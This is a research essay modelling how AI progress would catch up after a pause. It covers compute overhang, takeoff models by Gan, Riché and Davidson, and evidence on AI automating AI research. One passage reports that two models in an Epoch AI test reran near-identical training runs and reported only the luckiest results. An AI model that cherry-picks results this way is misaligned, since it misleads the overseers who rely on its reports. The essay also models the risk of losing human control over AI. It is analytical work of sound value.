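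Larger runs also cause new engineering problems. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow training down. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that the main value of better model designs has been to make larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that the paper's own measure of efficiency does not capture. Khatri and colleagues also found that some of their RL variants became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, a small fraction of their longest run.

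Developers normally discover such problems gradually, as they increase the scale of their runs. After a three-year pause on training, they might have enough chips for a run 27 or 90 times as large as their last one, but no experience with the sizes in between. They would probably try some intermediate runs first, since a failure at full size could waste months of computing time on most of their chips. This supports Stein-Perlman's guess that a very large run would go better after one a tenth as large.

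More chips also cannot shorten training indefinitely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that some training calculations have to happen in sequence. Each update to a model starts from the result of the one before. Developers can spread the work for a single update over more chips, but beyond some point larger updates bring little benefit. RL adds another delay, because the model has to finish a task before anyone can score the result. If a task takes an AI agent a full day, running a thousand copies produces a thousand results but still takes a day.

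Chips that developers can't use in their largest run could still run smaller experiments or serve customers. Both kinds of work divide easily among separate groups of chips, and neither requires a larger cluster than engineers already know how to operate.

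## How fast progress would catch up once a pause ended

Developers lose time during a pause but have better hardware when it ends. How much of the lost time they make up depends on whether AI capability comes mainly from the compute they have at the moment or from research that builds up over years. If it comes mainly from current compute, they can catch up with one large training run. Otherwise, they still have to do the research they missed, though more compute lets them do it faster.

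### When waiting shortens a computation

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that a researcher with a big enough computation should go to the beach before buying a computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. Suppose that a job would take *N* months on today's best affordable computer, and that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. A researcher who waits *s* months, then buys a computer and runs the whole job on it, finishes after

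*T* = *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the computation. The first month of waiting shortens it by about *N* × ln 2 / 18 months, which is more than a month only if *N* is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26. A job that takes less than 26 months will therefore finish earliest if it starts immediately. For a longer job, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, after which the computation takes 26 months. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months if started immediately is best delayed by 12 months. It then takes 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier than it would have without the delay.

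The faster the technology improves, the shorter the break-even job. If each year price-performance grows 1.35-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a dollar buys about four times as much effective compute after a year, and the break-even falls to 8.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months, because a longer one would lose out to a run that started later with better chips and methods.

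The formula also applies to a government-imposed wait. After three years at Gottbrath and colleagues' rate, computers are four times as fast. A 12-month job then takes three months and finishes 27 months late, instead of the 36 months it would be without faster computers. A 48-month job finishes on time. Since training runs last months rather than years, a long pause would delay any given run by most of the pause's length.

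The researcher can finish sooner by waiting only because the whole job has to run on one computer. Someone who could keep replacing the computer would do better to start at once, because any work done early would leave less to do later. AI developers add new chips all the time, so a pause always loses them some progress.

### Two extremes

In Stein-Perlman's two simplified models, progress after a pause either returns to its old curve or resumes at its old rate. Each model corresponds to a different view of where capability comes from.

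Suppose first that capability depends only on the compute and methods available at the time. A developer whose chips and methods kept improving during a pause can return to the old trend with one large training run. If the run takes six months, the developer is back on trend six months after the pause ends, however long it lasted.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that a training run after a three-year pause would be about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. He assumed that three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, would make hardware 64 times better, that algorithms would improve as much, and that developers would double their spending every year. This estimate is much too high. At 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, price-performance grows 3.3-fold in three years. With a 27-fold gain from algorithms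 and an eightfold rise in spending, the total increase is about 700-fold. That would still be a very large jump, but without the pause developers would have made the same increase in smaller steps.

At the other extreme, each advance builds on earlier research, and developers can't skip the research that the pause prevented. Suppose they can do one unit of research in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, because their compute keeps growing. If they pause for the third year, they miss four units. By the end of the fifth year they have done 27 units instead of 31, a total they would have reached three months earlier without the pause. They remain four units behind, but the delay keeps shrinking because they do research faster each year. By the end of the sixth year, it is only six weeks. If their research capacity had not grown, the delay would have stayed at a full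 year.

The evidence on compute and task length puts AI between the extremes. A 27-fold increase in training compute with unchanged algorithms yields about 15 months of progress at the older rate. If the stock of chips grew that much during a three-year pause on training, developers could recover about 15 of the 36 months with their first full-size run. How quickly they recovered the rest would depend on how much research they had been able to do during the pause and how fast they could do what remained.

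AI Impacts points out that the speed of catch-up also determines how much a leading developer loses by pausing alone. The developer keeps its lead over its rivals if it can return to the underlying curve whenever it likes, but uses up that lead if it can only resume at its old rate.

### A one-year pause during takeoff

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combined growing compute and accumulated research in one model. It covers a takeoff that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Compute, *K*, grows exponentially whatever developers do, and capability grows according to

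d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*

Here *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of research at capability *F*, and the exponent *ε* is the compute elasticity. Productivity rises with *F* because AI does more and better research as it improves.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. *ε* is 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research. Research is ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start. Without a pause, takeoff lasts 18 months. That figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

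The dates after a pause follow in three steps. First, compute quadruples every year, so with a constant share *x*, the term (*x* × *K*)^0.5 doubles every year. It is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12), with *t* in months. Second, dividing both sides of the equation by *φ*(*F*) gives

d*F*/*φ*(*F*) = constant × 2^(*t*/12) × d*t*

The left side depends only on capability, so getting from one level to another takes the same amount of research effort whenever it happens. The total effort developers have put in by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1.

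Third, a pause that starts in month *z* and lasts *δ* months loses the effort that would have gone in between those dates. Developers have to supply it later. A level of capability that they would have reached in month *t* now arrives in month *t*ₚ, where

2^(*t*ₚ/12) = 2^(*t*/12) + 2^((*z*+*δ*)/12) − 2^(*z*/12)

For a 12-month pause at the start, the right side of the formula at the end of takeoff is 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83, which gives a *t*ₚ of 23.2 months. Gan reports a resulting delay of 5.2 months. The other figures for the two pauses below are calculated from the paper's formula.

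| | No pause | 12-month pause at the start | 12-month pause at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resumes | – | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Capability reaches 0.5 | Month 15.1 | Month 21.1 | Month 25.6 |
| Takeoff ends | Month 18 | Month 23.2 | Month 27.3 |
| Net delay at the end | – | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |
| Active development | 18 months | 11.2 months | 15.3 months |
| Time from 0.5 to 1 | 2.9 months | 2.1 months | 1.7 months |

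When the early pause ends, developers have four times as much compute as when they stopped, so research goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause. The advantage shrinks as they catch up. By the end of takeoff, they reach each capability level only 5.2 months later than they would have without the pause, so they have about twice the compute they would have had at that level, and research goes about 1.35 times as fast.

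The later pause causes a longer delay because it interrupts research when developers have more compute and leaves them less time to catch up. Research also restarts at twice its normal speed and is still at 1.7 times normal at the end, so developers cover what would have been the last six months of takeoff in 3.3 months.

The growing productivity of AI research doesn't affect these end dates, because it speeds up progress near the end of takeoff with or without a pause. Given that takeoff would have lasted 18 months without a pause, only the growth of compute and the elasticity of the speed of progress to compute matter. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the *AI 2027* team expects ten times the compute to make takeoff about five times as fast, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. With that value, takeoff after the early pause ends in month 22, and the net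 delay falls from 5.2 months to 4.

### Longer pauses and slower hardware

The result depends much more on how long the pause lasts and how much compute accumulates during it. In the table below, developers pause for three years at the start of takeoff. Compute grows by a different amount during the pause in each case, then doubles every six months again. The 27-fold case matches the earlier estimate for chip sales that keep growing, and the threefold case matches the estimate for sales that stay level.

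| Growth in compute during a three-year pause | Length of takeoff after the pause | Net delay at the end |
|---|---|---|
| × 64 (doubling every six months) | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| × 27 | 5.2 months | 23.2 months |
| × 3 | 12.5 months | 30.5 months |
| None | 18 months | 36 months |

Even with the fastest hardware growth, the pause delays the end of takeoff by almost two years. Developers cannot recover more than 18 months, because takeoff would have taken only 18 months without the pause. But the pause also shortens takeoff to less than four months. It therefore helps people who want more time before the most capable systems arrive, but those who want more time with systems nearly that capable lose most of it unless hardware also slows down.

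These calculations assume that developers go as fast as they can when the pause ends. They don't have to. A lab that starts *τ* months late can follow the original schedule exactly by giving research a smaller share of its larger supply of compute:

*x*₀ × e^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *x*₀ × *K*(*u*)

*G* is the growth rate of compute, *x*₀ is the original share and *u* is the time since the start of development. Gan calls this the replay identity. After a one-year pause, an eighth of the lab's compute does as much as half of it did before. The lab can use the three eighths this frees for customers or safety research. Takeoff still takes the usual 18 months, so it ends in month 30, a year late.

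Catch-up growth is therefore partly a choice, but a single company can't easily avoid it if its competitors are using all their compute to go faster. Preventing it would probably take a rule that limited everyone's research after the pause.

A country that secretly broke an international pause would also benefit from hardware growth. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies a similar equation to a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops at the start of takeoff, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to copy as it gets closer. If both countries stop and the follower secretly resumes after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. Its compute has grown 16-fold by then, which makes its own research four times as fast. But Gan assumes the extra compute does not speed up copying,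 so catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters.

### What faster catch-up does to risk

Gan uses the model to ask whether a pause makes an irreversible loss of human control over AI more or less likely. To isolate the effect of timing, the calculation below assumes that safety research achieves nothing at all. The risk per month, or hazard, is then

hazard = *h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*

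The first term is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in the world, which adds up for as long as that AI is the most capable one. The second is the danger of moving to a more capable AI, whose properties nobody yet knows. This second danger is proportional to the speed of progress, so doubling the speed doubles the danger each month but halves how long it lasts, leaving its total unchanged.

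A pause adds hazard by keeping developers at one level of capability for longer, but it also lets them pass through all the later levels faster, which leaves less time for the first kind of danger. Without a pause, the total hazard over takeoff is 1.386, or a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.386)). A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028, because the first AI is not very dangerous, and removes 0.201 later. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%.

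A pause no longer reduces risk on net if it starts in month 12.8, and a later pause increases it. If developers stop in month 15, about halfway up the capability scale, the world spends a year with a much more dangerous AI, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 7.7 percentage points.

So in this model, fast catch-up makes an early pause safer. People who worry about an overhang expect the opposite, because they think fast progress is dangerous in itself. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

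If the danger of moving to a more capable AI instead rises with the square of speed, and the risk without a pause is still 75%, doubling the speed doubles this part of the total hazard. With Gan's other assumptions, the early pause then adds about 0.29 to this part, more than it removes from the rest, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 78%. Nobody has measured how this danger changes with speed. One argument for more than proportional growth is that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and respond, and more compute does little to speed them up.

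Both effects are small compared with what Gan's scenario assumes safety research can do. In that scenario, moving research compute into safety during a year-long pause near the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20%, even though developers then catch up quickly. If they pause at the very start and then keep to the original pace, the chance falls to 15%. If those figures are right, what researchers learn during a pause matters more than how fast AI progresses afterwards.

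The inputs to all these results are judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan assumed the growth of compute, its elasticity and the tenfold rise in research productivity, and said the numbers were what the example implies, not estimates. Gan also cited much lower estimates of risk, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

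Gan repeated the analysis with a 36-month takeoff. With this longer takeoff, an early one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.72, and a pause can start as late as month 30 without raising the risk. By the same formula as before, the net delay at the end is only two months, because developers have more time to catch up. Changing the length of takeoff therefore mostly doesn't change whether a pause raises or lowers the risk, but changing the assumption about speed can.

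### A pause before takeoff

Gan's pauses begin once AI has automated software engineering. Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers pauses that begin earlier. In Riché's model, capability is the sum of three quantities on a logarithmic scale: spending on training, the compute a dollar buys, and the capability that software gets from each unit of compute. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. Each quantity has a maximum, and the remaining distance to it is an overhang that AI can use up during takeoff.

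Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so developers who reduce one overhang beforehand leave another larger. Suppose a pause holds back software while spending and hardware grow. When takeoff starts, spending and hardware might have contributed two orders of magnitude more than they would have without the pause, and software two fewer. AI researchers can then find those two orders of magnitude of software improvements during takeoff, much faster than anyone can build chip factories. Takeoff is therefore faster than it would have been with less hardware and better software.

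Spending more on training also lets a developer run more AI researchers. If a developer spends 100 times as much on a training run, it trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. When training ends, the same chips can run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the smaller cluster could run of the smaller model. Riché assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies.

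The post's main example is faster investment, which Riché expects to have a similar effect to a pause that mainly slows software. If developers use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Almost all of this acceleration comes from the larger number of AI researchers, since without the effect of extra copies the maximum speed rises only from 25.5 to 28.

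The absolute numbers are not believable as forecasts. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, together a little over one order of magnitude a year. Riché set several parameters arbitrarily and stresses that only the relative changes matter. But even the relative changes depend on the number of copies, which is uncertain. Riché notes that developers might reduce that number by making models use more compute for each answer, as they have since done with reasoning models.

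One commenter objected that the spending overhang grows as the world spends more on AI chips, so developers who hold back their spending would face a larger overhang later. That is a reason to use it early. The objection weakens Riché's case against rapid investment more than the case against pausing software, since a growing supply of chips would mean even more hardware was available at the end of a pause.

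The two models are most useful for comparing different kinds of pause. In Gan's model, all capability research stops during the pause, and a year's extra compute makes research twice as fast afterwards. In Riché's model, a pause can also change the mix of hardware and software at the start of takeoff. If a pause held back chips but let software improve, Riché's model would predict a slower takeoff.

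### Delays that the formulas leave out

In both models, capability starts rising at full speed as soon as the pause ends, but in practice developers would first have to train new models. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest language-model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. A nine-month run would take up most of the 11.2 months that takeoff lasts after Gan's early pause, and developers would need to train several generations of models in that time. They would have to use shorter runs on more chips, but they can only shorten a run so far because some of its steps have to happen in order.

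Teams would also need rebuilding, and the staff who run the largest training runs would be out of practice. Recruiting newcomers may be less of a problem. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected a pause to deter many of them only if it lasted at least five years and people believed it would continue for longer.

Testing would also take time. The first models trained after a long pause could differ more from their predecessors than any earlier generation did, so evaluators would have less relevant experience. If the government required outside approval before each model's release or use in research, the reviews could easily take longer than the training.

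A one-time delay postpones the end of takeoff by less than its own length, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. In Gan's formula, spending three months hiring staff and preparing the first run is equivalent to lengthening the pause from 12 months to 15. Takeoff then ends in month 24.9 instead of 23.2, so the three-month delay postpones the end by only 1.6 months.

Delays that recur with every generation matter much more. If six of the original 18 months went to training steps, tests and experiments that extra compute can't shorten, takeoff would take at least six months after a pause of any length. This minimum matters most after long pauses. If compute doubled every six months throughout a five-year pause, Gan's formula would give a takeoff of just under one month. Many single training runs take longer than that, so the formula isn't a reasonable guide for a pause that long.

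If the pause had also stopped data center construction, the lead times Epoch AI estimated could add a one-time delay of years rather than months.

Other omissions could make progress after a pause faster than estimated. Gan assumes that developers learn nothing about improving AI during the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that even if all compute had to serve customers, companies might generate training data in advance, and people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Developers could also devote more of their compute to research when the pause ended. If they stopped serving customers and used all their compute for research instead of half, takeoff after the early one-year pause would take 8.6 months instead of 11.2.

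## How stored compute affects research done by AI

Chips already speed up AI research by running experiments and training models. As AI systems take over more of the research, chips also run those systems. A surplus of chips left by a pause would then give developers more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Gan's research equation represents both effects with a single elasticity, but they have different limits.

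### From chips to researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple formula for how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run:

copies = *A* × *I* / *c*

*I* is the compute the company sets aside to run copies of the AI, *c* is the compute one copy needs at the start, and *A* is how much more efficient algorithms have become since then.

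OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose it used 5% of them for AI researchers and each copy needed eight chips, as a commenter guessed for GPT-4. Those 87,000 chips would run about 10,900 copies. A copy can work 168 hours a week, so they would put in as many hours as about 46,000 people working 40 hours each. With ten times the chips, OpenAI could run about 109,000 copies. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, it could run about 326,000.

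The true numbers could be much higher, because one group of eight chips can usually serve many users at once, or much lower, because a model that reasons at length uses far more compute per task than GPT-4 did. The ratio is more reliable, since ten times as many chips will run ten times as many copies, however much compute each copy needs.

Because people still do part of the work, running ten times as many agents increases total research labor by less than tenfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, ten times as many agents would raise the total from 4.1 workdays to 32, or 7.8-fold. An agent's day is probably worth less, so the gain is probably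 smaller.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues).

### Whether hardware or software is the last obstacle

The connection between spare hardware and a sudden transition goes back to Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from a popular forecast that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap, that programmers would write human-level AI within two decades of that, and that it would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics doubted that good hardware would lead to good software. Shulman and Sandberg asked how fast the transition would be if the critics were right or wrong.

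Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that the speed of progress after human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle. If hardware is the last obstacle, someone will build human-level AI as soon as a project can afford enough computing power. That project will already be using nearly all the hardware it can get, so it can't run many more copies, and later progress can be only about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough, so whoever finds the missing idea can immediately run many copies, or run them very fast. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, noting that software can move to faster chips while a brain runs at a fixed rate.

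Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that a late but gradual arrival was hard to defend. A pause on AI research that did not restrict chip makers would create the conditions for a late, sudden arrival. Sandberg listed slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

His evidence for a software obstacle has not held up well. He noted that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, and 20 times as many people in computer science, had not made AI radically more intelligent. Since then, developers have made AI much more capable by training it with far more compute, so hardware now looks like a larger part of the obstacle. The original argument then implies that the transition should be fairly gradual if nobody pauses.

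But Shulman and Sandberg also assume that the first project has little hardware to spare, whereas a company that trains a modern model has enough chips to run a large workforce of copies. A hardware surplus after a pause would multiply that workforce, but the training chips alone would also allow a sudden increase.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model of this process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Takeoff in this model begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority.

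Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do the easiest fifth, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. One reason to expect a small gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large on three times the data takes about nine times the compute. A reason to expect a large gap is that AI is far better at some tasks than others, so it might do the easiest fifth long before it can do the hardest.

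Three quantities determine how fast developers cross the gap:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, chip performance and spending on training add up, and AI can raise all three. When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which speeds up work on algorithms and chips. AI also increases economic output, which pays for larger training runs. These improvements let developers train AI that can do still more tasks. Davidson guessed that by the 20% mark, AI would be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

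His 2023 results show how much this feedback matters:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of simulations that vary the inputs | 3 |

The simple estimate divides four orders of magnitude by an average growth of half an order of magnitude a year. In the simulations, a tenth of the takeoffs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5 years. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, and Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that, since AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

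Effective compute has since grown much faster than the model assumed. A later rerun raised the assumed growth rate from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and algorithmic progress. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in less than four years even without help from AI. This change alone moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2034. The rerun also assumed AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which meant full automation needed much less training compute than Davidson had thought. With both changes, the predicted date was late 2028.

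That date depends heavily on the 2.5%, which is a rough guess, and a more conservative version gave 2035. The rerun's fastest years are also hard to believe. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029, and about four of those come from more efficient hardware. Engineers would have to design, manufacture and install the new chips within two years, but building an advanced chip factory alone takes four or five years.

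In Davidson's framework, takeoff tends to be fastest when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, because a developer can increase that share much faster than manufacturers can make chips. A pause on training would leave more chips available for such an increase. The 90-fold increase in training compute that could follow a three-year pause would cover almost half of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. Davidson later raised a related worry about Plan A, a proposed slowdown.

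More chips also shorten the time between training a capable model and running enough copies of it. In *GATE*, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" there are to do them. Developers with a large surplus of compute could increase both at once.

### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but a company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers would not have a thousand times as many chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments, and leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress from accelerating.

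Whitfill and Wu describe progress in algorithms with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

*K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is research labor by people and AI, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Research effort, *F*, combines compute and labor:

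*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of compute. The dispute is mostly about *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at a smaller scale. If it is below 1, adding researchers can't raise research effort past a limit set by the amount of compute, because ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of it.

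The table below shows what happens to research effort when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. It gives compute and labor equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with the same compute for experiments | Research effort with ten times the compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 330 | × 354 |
| 1 | × 32 | × 100 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 20 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 10 |

Extra compute for experiments raises research effort by only 7% in the top row but multiplies it by ten in the bottom two. The bottleneck is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI researchers could cause very rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt fast progress after a pause in which the stock had grown. Developers gain from using the surplus to run more AI researchers if labor can replace compute, and to run more experiments if it can't.

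Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

A second version of the model counts experiments close in size to the leading AI models, instead of raw compute. Leading AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

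Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both come from only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every company and year. By contrast, estimates for OpenAI in 2024 that Cunningham and colleagues cite have nine times as much compute going to experiments as to final training runs. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in the second version and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's very close fit means little. In the first version, calculating the price of compute another way lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from above 1 to below 1.

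Ho and Whitfill concluded that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realize and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. For example, a company could give some teams more compute and others more staff, then compare their progress.

An episode at OpenAI provides a little direct evidence that experiments compete for chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the compute its reinforcement learning work used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

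How much a surplus of compute helps depends on what developers do with it. If research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, a company that gets ten times the chips and immediately trains a model ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. It would do better to keep the old model size for a while and run ten times as many experiments, but competition might lead it to train the larger model first.

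### Steps that have to happen in order

Extra compute helps less with work that researchers can't divide. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a superhuman coder. Using only 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 of these agents for every human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast but progress in algorithms only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

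A simple example gives about the same answer. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and two for waiting on experiments. If AI writes the code 100 times as fast, the project takes 2.08 weeks and goes 4.8 times as fast. Now suppose the company gets ten times as many chips, which shorten half of the waiting tenfold but can't shorten the other half. The project then takes 1.18 weeks, or 8.5 times as fast as at the start. It can't take less than the one week that the chips can't shorten, so the limit is a tenfold speedup.

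Some of these waits come from training, since each update to a model starts from the last one. Others arise because one result often determines the next experiment. With plenty of chips, developers can try many alternatives at once instead of one after another, though they still can't test a discovery before someone has made it. They would waste some compute on alternatives that an earlier result would have ruled out, but that matters less when compute is abundant.

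People can also slow the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research output is limited by tasks only humans can do, and that better AI technology gradually reduces the number of these tasks. Running more copies of the same AI would not help with them. This limit would matter if a pause ended before AI could choose research directions or judge results reliably.

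### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March.

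Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex inference code. Agents also still need human help with longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, staff stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

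Agents do much worse when they have to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method largely copied earlier work and achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

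Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. More compute could make this worse, since an agent with ten times the chips has ten times as many chances to find a lucky result, and people would have to check more false claims. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, already knew the human method but did not fully solve the task either. They failed to carry out the idea, so having more ideas would not have helped.

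*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. But these tests may go out of date quickly. Kinniment and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, notes that METR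 had to remove most of the evidence it found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.

O'Shei also mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI tools had made researchers 12 times as productive. If researchers were 12 times as productive and progress only doubled, something other than their labor was holding progress back. Self-reported productivity is unreliable, but data from OpenAI fit this pattern. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum post about OpenAI's November charts, that researchers' use of AI tools had risen about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. A shortage of chips would explain this, but so would a shift toward using agents for other work, such as analysis.

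Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples to keep progress at the same pace. Tripling efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, by about seven points. AI could therefore supply the extra effort by itself if each point made research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, and that the figure is rising.

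The threshold depends on how much progress extra research effort produces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI research in which a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9%, rather than the 1% that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If those estimates apply here, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13%, and AI has already passed the lower end of that range.

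A surplus of chips would speed up research from the day a pause ended, whether or not AI had reached this threshold. If AI had reached it, the surplus would also help sustain the acceleration, which a shortage of compute for experiments could otherwise cut short.

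## What past pauses and past hardware surpluses show

Nobody has halted AI development on a large scale and then resumed it, so the models of catch-up growth have no direct test. The closest evidence comes from other technologies whose development stopped and restarted, and from periods when computing hardware advanced faster than the methods that used it.

### Heninger's search

For AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's average cost and production over time. AI Impacts' investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, mostly of record performances.

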